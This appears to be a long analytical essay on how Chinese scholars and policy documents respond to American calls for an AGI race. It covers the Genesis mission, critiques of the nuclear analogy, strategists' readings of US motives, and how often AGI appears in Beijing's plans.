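Trump signed the Genesis order on 24 November 2025. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the secretary of energy is to bring the national laboratories, their supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one research system. The purpose is to speed up scientific discovery, so Genesis is not the AGI programme the Commission had requested, but it also takes the Manhattan Project as its model. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* reports that the order presents the race for dominance in AI as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

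A month after the order, a group at Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai published *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Its English summary calls Genesis a nationwide mobilisation comparable to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, and a sign of America's sense of urgency about technological competition. The report bases this on the policy's intensity and the scale of its organisation. There could hardly have been results after a month, and the White House had already made the Manhattan comparison, so the Fudan group was partly relying on Washington's own description.

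Cai and Wang repeat the comparison in the journal 当代中国与世界 (Contemporary China and the World). They cite the Fudan report for it, and Wang Yibo is an author of both texts, so the two amount to one opinion. Cai and Wang list Genesis alongside Stargate, faster permits for data centres, tax credits for chip factories and emergency powers over energy supply as ways Trump's government is increasing its control over what AI needs. They also describe companies becoming partners in state policy, pointing to the May 2026 agreements that let seven of them, including Google and OpenAI, work on the military's most secret networks. A reader could conclude that Washington is already mobilising its AI industry without a Manhattan-style agency to run it.

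Cai and Wang want China to keep building its own technology, take a leading part in global AI governance and work more with developing countries. They present this as a different path from American technological hegemony, and they do not ask Beijing to copy the programme. They also worry that companies drawn into a technological race will neglect safety.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library and information centre, take a more practical interest in Genesis. They treat it as a rival's plan that China can draw ideas from. Their paper, *对美国创世纪计划26个挑战的关键问题及AI解决方案的分析*, examines the 26 scientific problems that the US Department of Energy published for the programme in February 2026. It records the practical need, the scientific difficulty and the proposed AI techniques for each problem, sorts the problems into six fields, and draws lessons for China's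 national strategy on AI for science.

These texts are all analysis. A search found no foreign ministry reply to Genesis, just as it found none to the Commission, and the absence is equally weak evidence in both cases. All three groups accurately describe Genesis as a programme for AI in science, not as an attempt to build AGI. But Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that the first challenges made public include nuclear weapons work, which gives a Chinese military planner a reason for concern unrelated to AGI.

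The name "Manhattan Project" also has a particular meaning in Chinese policy writing. Li and Yu (2023), two scholars of public policy at Fudan, group it with Apollo and with "two bombs, one satellite", the Chinese programme that produced nuclear weapons and a satellite. They treat all three as examples of the old whole-nation system, in which the state concentrated resources on one clear technological goal, made a person or organisation responsible for it, and had little concern for cost.

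The Communist Party now wants a new version of this system that works in a market economy, and Li and Yu think there are few suitable past models for it. They wrote a year before the Commission's report, so they were not answering it. But a Chinese reader who shares their view would probably see an AI Manhattan Project as a return to a method that China knows well and has been trying to update. Some Chinese writers have also called for a "two bombs, one satellite" effort in AI.

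### Su and Jia's case against the nuclear comparison

Su and Jia's 2025 article *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), published in 国际政治研究, Peking University's journal of international politics, criticizes three proposals for governing AI like nuclear technology. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to restrict the spread of the most capable AI as governments restrict nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison proposed using the lessons of nuclear arms control to prevent an AI arms race. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in July 2023 for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su and Jia say that Guterres was drawing on Kissinger and Allison, but the Kissinger and Allison article they cite appeared three months after his speech.

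Chinese commentators accept that comparing AI to nuclear technology has some appeal. Both have civilian and military uses, both could cause disasters, and both arrived at a time of rivalry between great powers. The commentators think the comparison rests on a theory from international relations about "leading sector" technologies, which holds that a country gains power by mastering the key invention of its age before others do. The usual examples are steam-powered textiles in Britain and chemicals in Germany.

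Their main objection to this theory comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a new technology changes the balance of power when it spreads through a whole economy. Electricity took about 50 years to raise productivity growth. If Ding is right, it matters less who invents something first than who puts it to use most widely, and on this point Su and Jia think AI and nuclear technology are far apart. They borrow a contrast from Denis Hayes, the organiser of the first Earth Day, who thought nuclear power needed central control while solar power suited loose local organisation. They put AI with solar power, and set out the differences in a table:

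| Level | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Concentrated development and use, with limited applications | Reliance on open source and loose self-organisation, so it spreads more easily |
| Risk | Clear risks, marked by "information asymmetry" | Dispersed and uncertain risks, marked by "common ignorance" |
| Control | Centralised authority | A "regime complex" of overlapping rules that differ widely between countries |

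They use "information asymmetry" to mean that a nuclear regulator knows what can go wrong but not where the danger lies. "Common ignorance" means that no one, including regulators, can predict what risks AI will pose or where they will appear.

Su and Jia offer two explanations for why people make the comparison anyway. Many scholars who study AI and war spent years studying nuclear weapons, so they draw on what they know. Others use the comparison because it helps their cause. Su and Jia accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War analogy to mobilise the public and push for a harder line on China.

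Su and Jia call one error that results from comparing AI to nuclear weapons the disruptive-technology misreading. Both technologies are exceptional for their time, but that similarity explains little about how either works. Su and Jia think the comparison strengthens the belief that AI is a revolutionary force in world politics, and so helps turn it into a security matter. Governments tend to restrict security technologies to a few participants working in secret, as they did with nuclear weapons, and Su and Jia fear the same would happen to open AI research. They also warn that a country fixated on AI may neglect other fields and miss the next important technology.

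The mechanism is plausible, but Su and Jia have little evidence that the nuclear comparison had this effect. They cite research on political narratives, but no decision that an official made because of a nuclear analogy. They also say that belief in AI's revolutionary importance became widespread only in recent years, and that people still doubted it before 2022. ChatGPT could explain that change at least as well as any analogy, and AI's military uses would have interested defence ministries anyway. Their argument is stronger if they mean only that the analogy made an existing concern worse.

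Their other error is to treat US-China competition as another Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union led separate blocs with almost no economic ties and competed for the same global dominance. China and the United States depend on each other's trade and supply chains, other countries have more influence than they did then, and one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Su and Jia think that describing AI as a contest one side must win could push the two countries into the arms race that the Cold War comparison is supposed to prevent. They also warn that nuclear-style controls would remind developing countries of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricted latecomers, and might encourage them to rush ahead before any rules were settled.

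Their main policy example is the January 2025 American framework for chip and model exports, which sorted countries into groups and kept the most advanced products from China. They regard it as a Cold War instrument and think the blockade will only speed up the development of Chinese substitutes, citing DeepSeek. Trump withdrew the framework that May, but Cai and Wang report that he did so because he thought it bureaucratic and bad for American companies.

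Su and Jia propose that scholars first focus again on the technology itself, accept that its future is uncertain and stop treating it mainly as a security problem. Scholars should then calm the public by comparing AI to things that don't cause panic, such as electricity, the steam engine, the internet or food safety, and discuss present risks separately from superintelligence and doomsday scenarios. Su and Jia also want governments to avoid policy driven by fear, make decisions openly and involve companies and other countries in making the rules.

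This remedy is weak because they call the public's fears excessive after arguing that nobody can foresee the risks. If nobody can, that supports reassurance no more than alarm. They also suggest biotechnology as a comparison, but it is not very reassuring, since its dangers include engineered diseases.

### Does the argument apply to a state AGI project?

Su and Jia only briefly address people who want to race. They observe that two opposing camps use the nuclear comparison. One concludes that AI is so dangerous that governments must control it strictly, and the other that AI matters so much to national power that any controls would mean losing. The Commission belongs in the second camp, and part of Su and Jia's argument applies to it.

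Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover on AGI. This is the simplest form of the leading-sector theory, and Ding's evidence counts against it. A government project could produce the first AGI while the rest of the economy changed little, and a rival that adopted slightly worse systems more widely might gain more. The case for the Commission's proposal quoted in Martina and Tong's Reuters story is also compatible with this, because it rests on the advantage of being "first to exploit" rapid technological change, which is different from inventing first.

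But Ding's point doesn't answer the military argument for racing. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage long before it has spread through the economy. If he is right, the slow adoption of electricity is a poor guide, because superintelligence would do much of the inventing itself. Su and Jia don't address this argument, which is the strongest reason for an AGI project. They mention superintelligence only to say it should not dominate public discussion.

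The warning about secrecy applies more directly to the Commission's proposal than to anything Bengio or Guterres wanted. A Manhattan-style programme would almost certainly move leading researchers into secret work and make cooperation with foreigners suspect. Su and Jia, however, base this prediction on the history of nuclear weapons. That is reasonable because their claim is about how governments behave rather than how the technology works, but it means the nuclear comparison is useful for some purposes after all.

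The objection about the Cold War partly applies. The original Manhattan Project was a wartime effort prompted by fear of a German bomb, so an advocate of an AI version needn't believe that China is another Soviet Union. Su and Jia's point about economic ties does weaken the case for an all-out race, because a crash programme would damage companies on both sides, but those ties are loosening. Lu and Cai count 3,163 organisations on the American export blacklist by late September 2025, many of them Chinese, and don't expect the two countries' AI industries to stop separating soon.

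Other parts of the article concern only arms control. Su and Jia point out that inspectors can monitor uranium and plutonium more easily than algorithms and data, that the superpowers negotiated nuclear controls after scares such as the Cuban missile crisis, and that AI needs more varied rules than a treaty between two states. These are serious problems for an international agency that would control AI as nuclear technology is controlled, but the Commission wanted the United States to build AGI before China did and did not propose such an agency. The difficulty of inspecting a rival's work could even encourage the United States to race, because neither side could be sure the other had stopped.

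Someone can reject the Manhattan model and still support the race. In the United States, Chessen and Martell (2025) object to the Commission's proposal in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* because they consider the Manhattan Project too narrow an example. They prefer Apollo, which they describe as an effort by the whole of society, but they still regard American leadership in AGI as vital. Their approach would address some of Su and Jia's complaints about secrecy and narrowness, but it would continue the contest with China.

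### Computing power and the spread of AI

Su and Jia base their contrast between AI and nuclear technology on the claim that AI spreads easily. The cost of the most advanced models casts doubt on that claim. They acknowledge that large language models turned computing power into a bottleneck, but only as an example of how unpredictable AI is, and they do not consider what this means for their table.

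Cai and Wang describe a much more concentrated industry, in which a few companies hold the core technology, computing power and market share. They cite a Stanford report that industry has long led the development of new models, and a report to Congress that gives American companies 46% of the world's chip design, 42% of sales of chip-making equipment and 72% of design software and licences. At least for building the largest systems, a $500 billion plan like Stargate looks more like a nuclear programme than like rooftop solar panels. A government that wanted an AGI project would have to deal with only a handful of companies.

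Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Lu and Cai report that developers have produced more than ten thousand models from Alibaba's open Qwen series. They also say that DeepSeek's R1 came close to Western models with a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4. That comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's achievement, because GPT-4 was nearly two years older and training had become more efficient for everyone. Still, it suggests that a lead in computing power may not hold off competitors for long.

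Lu and Cai conclude that open models naturally avoid American chip bans, since nobody has to ship any hardware. This is true of distributing a model, but people who download one still need chips to run it, and a laboratory needs many more to train its successor. So the first row of Su and Jia's table describes the use of AI much better than the production of frontier models. A state running an AGI project could therefore probably concentrate the work, but might struggle to keep the results to itself.

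Su and Jia weaken their own contrast further when they discuss regulation. They think governments should control the important components through which AI spreads, but leave finished products alone to let innovation continue. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate for control because they are scarce, physical and hard to make, and therefore easier to track than an algorithm. Controlling them would lead towards the kind of American export controls that Su and Jia criticise as Cold War thinking, although one could support chip controls without wanting to single out China.

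Openness also depends on people's decisions, since companies can keep their weights secret and a government can make them do so. Su and Jia recognise this when they fear that treating AI as a security matter would end open research, but in their table they present openness as built into the technology. If Washington adopted the Commission's plan, the most advanced American work would become more secret and concentrated, making AI more like nuclear technology, which Su and Jia say it does not resemble.

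## How do Chinese strategists explain American motives, and who accepts the race?

Most of the Chinese specialists in international security considered here think American leaders talk about an AI race because they fear losing their lead. These scholars seldom discuss AGI, and they disagree about what China should do. Some want Washington to stop talking about a race. Others accept that the two countries are competing and want China to build up its own technology or armed forces. In China, scientists and company founders argue most openly for reaching AGI, and at least one prominent scientist did so before the American essays of 2024 appeared.

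The strategists work at universities and write under their own names, so their views are not official statements. But Chinese universities are state institutions with Party committees, and public grants supported two of the articles discussed below.

### A request to Washington

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains five essays by Chinese scholars. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, published them in June 2026, a month after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. The centre is closer to the government than an ordinary university department. In a note at the end of the Chinese edition, it reports doing research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. Since 2019 it has also held 14 rounds of talks on AI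 and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. These are Track 2 talks, in which scholars, former officials and other experts meet outside government channels.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, wrote her essay before the summit. She thinks Washington's approach to AI has moved from governing innovation to strategic competition, and that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. She briefly explains the motive, saying that no major power wants to fall behind and that treating China purely as a rival may produce political agreement inside the United States.

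Her main concern is that politicians who treat every advance in AI as a gain for one side and a loss for the other will find it hard to support joint safety work on dangers that both countries face, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. She also expects governments to have more trouble telling a technical failure from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. Officials who already assume the worst about their rival would be more likely to mistake a failure for an attack.

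Events partly support Xiao's view. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and two years later their leaders were still agreeing to resume them. But Xiao does not try to show that race language caused the gap, and tariffs, chip controls or the change of president could also explain it. The Tsinghua and Brookings experts kept meeting throughout, and in November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. So race language did not prevent all cooperation, though the 2024 agreement concerned a danger that both governments already understood well.

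Xiao asks only Washington to change its outlook. She describes China's governance initiatives and exchanges between experts, but leaves out what the Chinese military is doing with AI. Her colleague Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, takes a milder view of the Americans. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both governments said they would continue cooperating on AI. Sun takes this as a sign that both Republican and Democratic administrations see a need to keep dealing with China.

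### Two roads to AGI

The essay that deals most directly with AGI is by Lu Chuanying, a professor and vice dean at Tongji University in Shanghai and vice president of a Shanghai association on AI and social development. He defines AGI as a system that can learn, reason and adapt across different fields, a lower standard than the human-level one in most of the American texts. He thinks the United States and China are taking different paths to AGI.

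Lu describes the American approach as centred on models, with AGI as the final goal of innovation. In his account, a few large companies do most of the work, while the government sets strategy, pays for basic research and regulates safety. The Americans expect that leading in the technology will let them set the world's standards. Lu thinks this approach is good at producing breakthroughs quickly, but that it puts so much money and computing power into one technical method that changing course would be hard if the method stopped working.

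Lu describes China's path as centred on infrastructure. The state builds computing networks and data systems, opens factories and public services to AI applications, and coordinates its own departments, so that AI abilities spread through the economy and accumulate there. AGI then becomes a basic capability for national development rather than a finish line. Lu acknowledges that this approach makes coordination expensive and breakthroughs hard to predict. He also says that China does not bet "exclusively" on the most advanced models, a wording that still allows for large bets on them.

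Lu is the least suspicious of American motives among these authors. He treats both approaches as rational choices by countries with different institutions and says neither is simply better. But he does not think AGI can be left to the market. He calls it a public good and a strategic asset, and argues that its cost, uncertain timing and effects on society require the state to coordinate computing power, data, talent and capital over a long period. In his view the state should make the search affordable and politically acceptable without choosing the technology. American advocates of a national AGI programme could agree with much of this. Lu ends by describing the search for AGI as a test of how well states can coordinate, so he rejects a sprint to a single finish line but still accepts a contest between political systems.

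His account of the American side is less reliable. He says the United States began systematically laying the groundwork for AGI in 2016 with the Obama administration's report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. But that report said general AI was at least decades away and that long-term concerns about it should have little effect on current policy. He also describes OpenAI's Stargate project as the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, but Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate alongside Trump.

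Both mistakes make American policy look more deliberate and more focused on AGI than it was, but Lu does not use them to argue for a Chinese crash programme.

### When both sides want to gain

Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University's School of International Studies, wrote the Tsinghua report's essay on military AI. He accepts that a race exists, blames both sides for it and warns that they could "win the race but lose security". The United States wants to keep its military advantage. Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the Chinese armed forces, which are supposed to be basically modern by 2035 and world-class by the middle of the century. China says it does not seek an AI arms race and senior American officers have signalled restraint, but Qi thinks neither country is willing to look weak. Each feels pressured by the other's new systems and spends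 at least as much to catch up.

This resembles what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Qi thinks the situation is worse. In a classic security dilemma, both states would be content with things as they are if they could trust each other, but he argues that the United States and China both hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. In English he writes that this is "not simply" a security dilemma, while in the Chinese edition he says outright that it is not one.

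The difference affects what could stop the race. Two states that only want safety can both benefit by showing each other that their intentions are defensive. If both want an advantage, honest information about their intentions would confirm each side's fears. But Qi does not establish that both want one. His evidence is that both governments are investing heavily to stay ahead, and a state that only feared falling behind might do the same. Elsewhere in the essay he describes a cycle driven by mutual suspicion, which is close to the ordinary security dilemma.

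He proposes a modest channel for the two governments to check whether a dangerous AI incident is real, local, faked or still spreading. They would exchange only basic facts, such as when it happened, which sector it affected and what anyone has done to contain it, and would leave the question of blame until later. This could work even between governments that trust each other very little.

### Where race talk fits in Qi's scheme

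Qi had set out a broader theory a year earlier. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), argues that a single scale from competition to cooperation cannot describe how countries deal with each other over AI. He classifies each area of AI by how much harm it could cause and how easily people can identify the risk. Errors in an algorithm or leaks of data are relatively easy to find by testing. Risks that emerge slowly, or from several systems interacting in a complicated setting, are much harder to find. The two properties give four kinds of relationship:

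| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to identify** | Regulation and control: rivals cooperate to avoid disaster, as over human control of nuclear weapons | Joint development: countries share standards and methods, as in a German-Chinese digital factory |
| **Harder to identify** | Race and confrontation: each side fears the other's advantage, as with autonomous weapons and large language models | Cautious separation: countries limit contact and go their own way, as over the energy use of data centres |

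Qi does not place AGI in the table. By his definitions it would probably belong under race and confrontation, because its dangers could be enormous and nobody can test for most of them in advance. He also thinks relationships can move between the boxes. Rivals who had been racing might begin to cooperate on controls if scientists found better ways to detect a technology's dangers.

The scheme explains why the same two governments can agree about nuclear weapons and fight over chips, but it is harder to use for prediction. Qi names AI in military command and decision-making as a typical case of racing, yet he classifies AI and nuclear weapons as a case of control, apparently because Xi and Biden had already reached an agreement. He also uses "identify" in two ways. At first it refers to engineers finding a fault, but when he discusses the race it also covers one government judging another's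 intentions, which better testing would not settle.

Qi's evidence for American motives is more relevant to whether race writings feed a race. He attributes the American desire to win to concerns about national security, global influence and ideology, citing an article by the American Edge Project, a technology industry advocacy group; a 2022 article in a US Army journal; and Sam Altman's July 2024 opinion piece in the *Washington Post*. He also quotes Gina Raimondo, who said in 2021, as commerce secretary, that China must not be allowed to write the rules on AI. He then moves directly to export controls and pressure on other countries to choose sides.

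Qi, a Chinese strategist, treats what private Americans write and what their government does as parts of one policy. That is reasonable, since Altman had long been asking Washington for support. But Qi relies on none of the five best-known race writings, and the harm to China came from the official measures. He also describes China influencing America, saying that DeepSeek's R1 made Americans more inclined to compete.

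### Rivals who depend on each other

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Institute of International Studies, gives the fullest explanation of American fear, in an article she wrote under a major project of China's national social science fund. In March 2025 she also published an article on AI governance in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, in a series on studying Xi Jinping's thought. The authorities therefore trust her to explain policy to the public.

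Cai Cuihong (2025), in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), starts from the theory, made popular by Graham Allison, that a rising power and a frightened established power tend to drift into war. She thinks AI strengthens this tendency. It could change the balance of power between countries in years instead of decades, and almost any civilian advance in AI may also have a military use. A government can count a rival's nuclear warheads by satellite or under a treaty, but it cannot easily measure what the rival's AI models can do, so it may overreact to an ability that does not exist.

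In her account, Washington restricts chips because it fears its lead is shrinking fast, while Beijing fears the restrictions will permanently lock China into a lower position. She describes these as mirrored fears, in which the established power exaggerates the rising power's hostility and the rising power overestimates the established power's intention to hold it down. She presents this as a general pattern, but it implies that China misjudges the United States too, which is an unusual concession in a literature that mostly explains American policy as a bid for hegemony.

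Her figures show why each side could feel insecure. A Chinese official could worry about the American lead in resources, because the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end computing power for AI, against China's 14%, and private investment in American AI in 2024 was almost twelve times the Chinese total. An American could worry that China is catching up, because the gap between the two countries' best models on major tests shrank from double digits in 2023 to almost nothing in 2024.

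Cai Cuihong sees China and the United States as rivals that depend on each other, and she does not conclude that conflict is inevitable. China needs American chips and software, American companies want Chinese customers, and researchers in both countries use the same open code. Neither country can protect itself alone from AI systems that escape control. She calls this "symbiotic rivalry", in which the two compete inside a shared system and the need to keep it stable limits how far either can go. To show that Americans recognise this, she quotes the 2021 report of Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI, which warned that a complete break with China would deprive American companies of talent, suppliers and markets.

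That is a fair use of the report, but in another passage she attributes the warning that America could lose its lead within years to the National Security Council, while her footnote cites Schmidt's commission. This is probably a slip, since the two bodies have similar Chinese names and she gives the right one elsewhere, but it presents an advisory commission's opinion as that of the president's own security staff. She also uses RAND's papers on AGI and national security loosely, citing them for points about AI in general, including the danger that AI makes it tempting to strike first. She does not discuss whether AGI would change her argument, though a sudden breakthrough that gave one country an overwhelming advantage could make much of the mutual dependence she describes irrelevant.

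Her advice to China is also in tension with her theory. She wants it to produce its own chips, models and data systems, take a larger part in setting world standards, and stay active in international research. Self-reliance would protect China from American pressure, but it would also weaken the economic ties that she expects to restrain both sides. She has herself described how American export controls speed up Chinese research, which then makes Washington more anxious.

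### From an American threat to a Chinese build-up

Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao take the argument furthest towards arming. Ding is an assistant research fellow at an institute for global security governance at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang is an associate professor at Fudan's development institute. Their article comes from a project on AI in American nuclear forces under Shanghai's official plan for social science research. It appeared in a journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a city government think tank.

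Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of America's AI Weapons Programme on China-US Strategic Stability"), explain American motives simply as a wish to keep absolute military superiority and hegemony. They judge the effect of American military AI on China by two standards from nuclear strategy, crisis stability and arms race stability, and think it damages both. Crisis stability is high when neither side could gain much by striking first, and arms race stability is high when new weapons on one side do not push the other to build more.

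These strategists argue that American leaders would have more reason to attack first in a crisis if they came to believe that AI would let them destroy most of China's nuclear weapons and intercept the rest. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so it relies on having enough missiles left to retaliate after an attack. AI can search enormous quantities of images and signals, which could help American forces find China's missile bases and submarines. It could also improve American missile defences, which would have fewer missiles to stop after a first strike.

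Ding and Jiang's evidence is strongest on surveillance. They cite Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that has used AI to analyse drone video since 2017, and press reports of secret American work on predicting nuclear missile launches. Other examples are much weaker, such as a university team's program trained to find suspected Chinese air defence sites in satellite pictures, and Ding and Jiang's suggestion that the new B-21 bomber might one day deliver nuclear weapons without a crew. They acknowledge that the United States promises to keep a human in charge of any nuclear decision, but they expect the promise to erode because commanders short of time will rely on whatever the machine recommends.

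They write that American military AI forces China to strengthen its own forces, and they list what China has been developing, including the DF-41 and DF-17 missiles, drones, electronic warfare and better ways of hunting submarines. In their conclusions they recommend that China improve its theory of AI warfare, its chips, networks and algorithms, and its early warning and command systems. They hope that China can "overtake on the bend", a common Chinese phrase for using a change in technology to pass the leader. They also recommend international rules for military AI and cooperation with the United States, but they put the build-up first.

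American race writings could create a race only if people in China read American conduct as hostile and concluded that China must build more. Ding and Jiang show that Chinese scholars can publish this reasoning in a respectable journal and do not find it controversial.

But the article concerns military AI, not AGI. A program that finds submarines does not need human-level intelligence, and the authors worry about American weapons and command systems, not essays about superintelligence. Their advice also follows the 2022 Party congress, which they quote and which had already called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces, so they may be justifying a decision more than prompting one. Still, better chips and more computing power would serve both military AI and AGI, so a military build-up could speed up AGI research without anyone in Beijing having decided to race for it.

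Ding and Jiang also apply a different standard to each country. They say that AI in American command systems leads to hasty decisions and misplaced trust in machines, but that in Chinese systems it gives leaders more time to decide and more accurate information, and so improves crisis stability. This is partly defensible, because a country with fewer nuclear weapons may become less nervous, and so less dangerous, if it is sure that it could retaliate. But a Chinese commander under pressure could trust a faulty program as easily as an American commander could, and the Pentagon could make the same case for its own systems. An American analyst who read their recommendations would have reason to see a Chinese build-up that Washington must answer.

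### Chinese advocates of AGI

Some prominent people in China do want to reach AGI, and they did not get the idea from American strategists. Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020, directs the government-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He is also a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body, and at its March 2023 meeting he proposed that China give AGI the same strategic importance as the "two bombs, one satellite" programme.

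Zhu made the comparison 15 months before "Situational Awareness" and 20 months before the US-China Commission's recommendation, so neither text could have inspired him. Older American talk of an AI race may have, and ChatGPT had come out only four months earlier. He presented AGI as a high ground in international scientific competition, which is a kind of race argument. He also doubts that scaling up language models will lead to AGI, and prefers systems that learn from little data and act on their own values. A Chinese programme based on his ideas would look quite different from the one American authors fear.

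His institute would benefit from such a programme, just as American contractors would benefit from an American one. His proposal is good evidence that a scientist with access to a national forum wanted a state programme, but members of the conference submit thousands of proposals a year and the government need not adopt any of them.

Company founders have other reasons. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. He wanted Chinese companies to do original research instead of following others, and said that a lack of advanced chips held DeepSeek back more than a lack of money. Eddie Wu, a co-founder of Alibaba and its chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal in AI. He was explaining a large investment in data centres and had commercial reasons to sound ambitious.

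These statements are evidence against the claim that nobody in China is trying to build AGI. They do not show that the Chinese government is racing, because a company can pursue AGI for profit or prestige while the government cares mainly about factories and public services. American readers who treat Liang's ambition as Beijing's plan make the same unsupported inference as Qi, who treats Altman's opinion piece as evidence of Washington's plan.

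### What the scholarship can reveal about private views

Published work shows that Chinese scholars can safely argue that both countries want an advantage, that a rising power overestimates the hostility it faces, that the state should coordinate work on AGI, and that China should arm in response to the United States. Officials who need to justify any of these positions can find a published argument for it. But the articles don't show which position the leadership prefers, or whether it has thought much about AGI.

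Scholars also write for particular readers. The Tsinghua centre published its essays in Chinese and English just as the governments were preparing to talk, when arguments for cooperation suited the moment. Ding and Jiang wrote for Chinese specialists in a Chinese journal. But the Tsinghua essays give little support to the suspicion that Chinese scholars offer friendly arguments to foreigners and harder ones at home. Xiao and Lu make the same arguments in both editions, and Qi is equally frank about Chinese military ambitions in both.

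A scholar's closeness to the state also doesn't show whether the scholar's ideas shape policy or follow it. The ministries that pay for research at the Tsinghua centre presumably want its advice, but they may set the questions, and a researcher who hopes for another contract has reason to stay close to policy. Chinese think tanks also write secret reports to the leadership, which might be blunter than anything in a journal.

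Qi hints at these scholars' influence in the Chinese edition, where he writes that talks between Chinese and American experts have already had a real effect on policy, though he gives no example. He says the next goal is to break down barriers between departments so that the experts' findings reach the people who make decisions about military security. Qi, who takes part in these debates himself, evidently thinks that much of this work does not reach them yet.

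## Does Beijing's own policy treat AGI as a race?

China's leaders have described AI as a field of international competition since at least 2017, but their main policy documents seldom mention AGI and mostly measure success by the size of the AI industry and how widely people use its products. Analysts outside China disagree about how to interpret this. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, an issue of his newsletter High Capacity, argues that Beijing does not seem to care about a race to AGI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, read largely the same documents and concluded that AGI is one of the Party's top priorities in technology. Johnson is a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, and wrote the article for its journal China Brief.

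### How the documents use the term

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The term 通用人工智能 (general AI) appears in it once, in a box of research topics in basic theory. The topic, "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论), is the last of five under big data intelligence.

The rest of the plan contains plenty that an American advocate of a race would recognise. It calls AI a new focus of international competition. It says China should build a first-mover advantage, occupy the commanding heights of the technology and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also calls for "hybrid" intelligence that approaches or exceeds the human level in learning and thinking. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because "hybrid" means people and machines working together,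 with a human in the loop. On risks, the plan tells officials to watch the effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

For the next few years, national policy documents rarely mentioned general AI systems, Heide noted in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. That changed on 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, when the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, met to discuss the economy. A sentence in Xinhua's English report, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), begins "Importance must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence" and goes on to call for a good environment for innovation and a high alert against risks.

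The sentence comes straight after one about charging points for electric cars, in a passage on modernising industry. Most of the readout is about weak demand, housing, local debt and jobs. Ministries look to sentences like this for guidance, but this one included no target, budget or deadline.

The Politburo also holds study sessions, at which an outside expert lectures to the members. On 25 April 2025 it held its first on AI since 2018, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The official readout does not contain the term 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence). Its headline includes the phrase 突出应用导向 (giving priority to practical applications), and Xi Jinping wanted companies to lead in turning research into products.

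Xi also used the language of competition. He said China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to get ahead and gain an advantage in AI (占领先机、赢得优势). He called on the country to use the "new whole-nation system", the updated version of the method that produced China's atomic bomb. He wanted this effort concentrated on high-end chips and basic software, and did not name a model or a level of intelligence to reach.

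The State Council's AI Plus opinions, issued in August 2025, set targets for uptake of applications such as new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is supposed to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the programme. The opinions do begin with science, with the aim of using AI to speed up fundamental discoveries, and CSET's introduction to its translation, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, mentions support for research along various AI paths. But the headline targets measure uptake, so China could meet them with models much like those it already has.

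The newest document is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States began restricting advanced chips. According to Agent Phenomenology's *Observatory*, the plan calls for exploring "development pathways toward general artificial intelligence". That website's summaries are compiled by machine, so they are weak evidence for the wording of a Chinese document.

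If the quotation is accurate, general AI is back in a national plan, this time as its own line of research, and Chan's account, written a month earlier, needs amending. The website goes too far in taking the phrase to mean that the state now considers AGI a strategic imperative, because planners ask scientists to explore pathways when nobody knows which approach will work.

### AGI or general-purpose AI?

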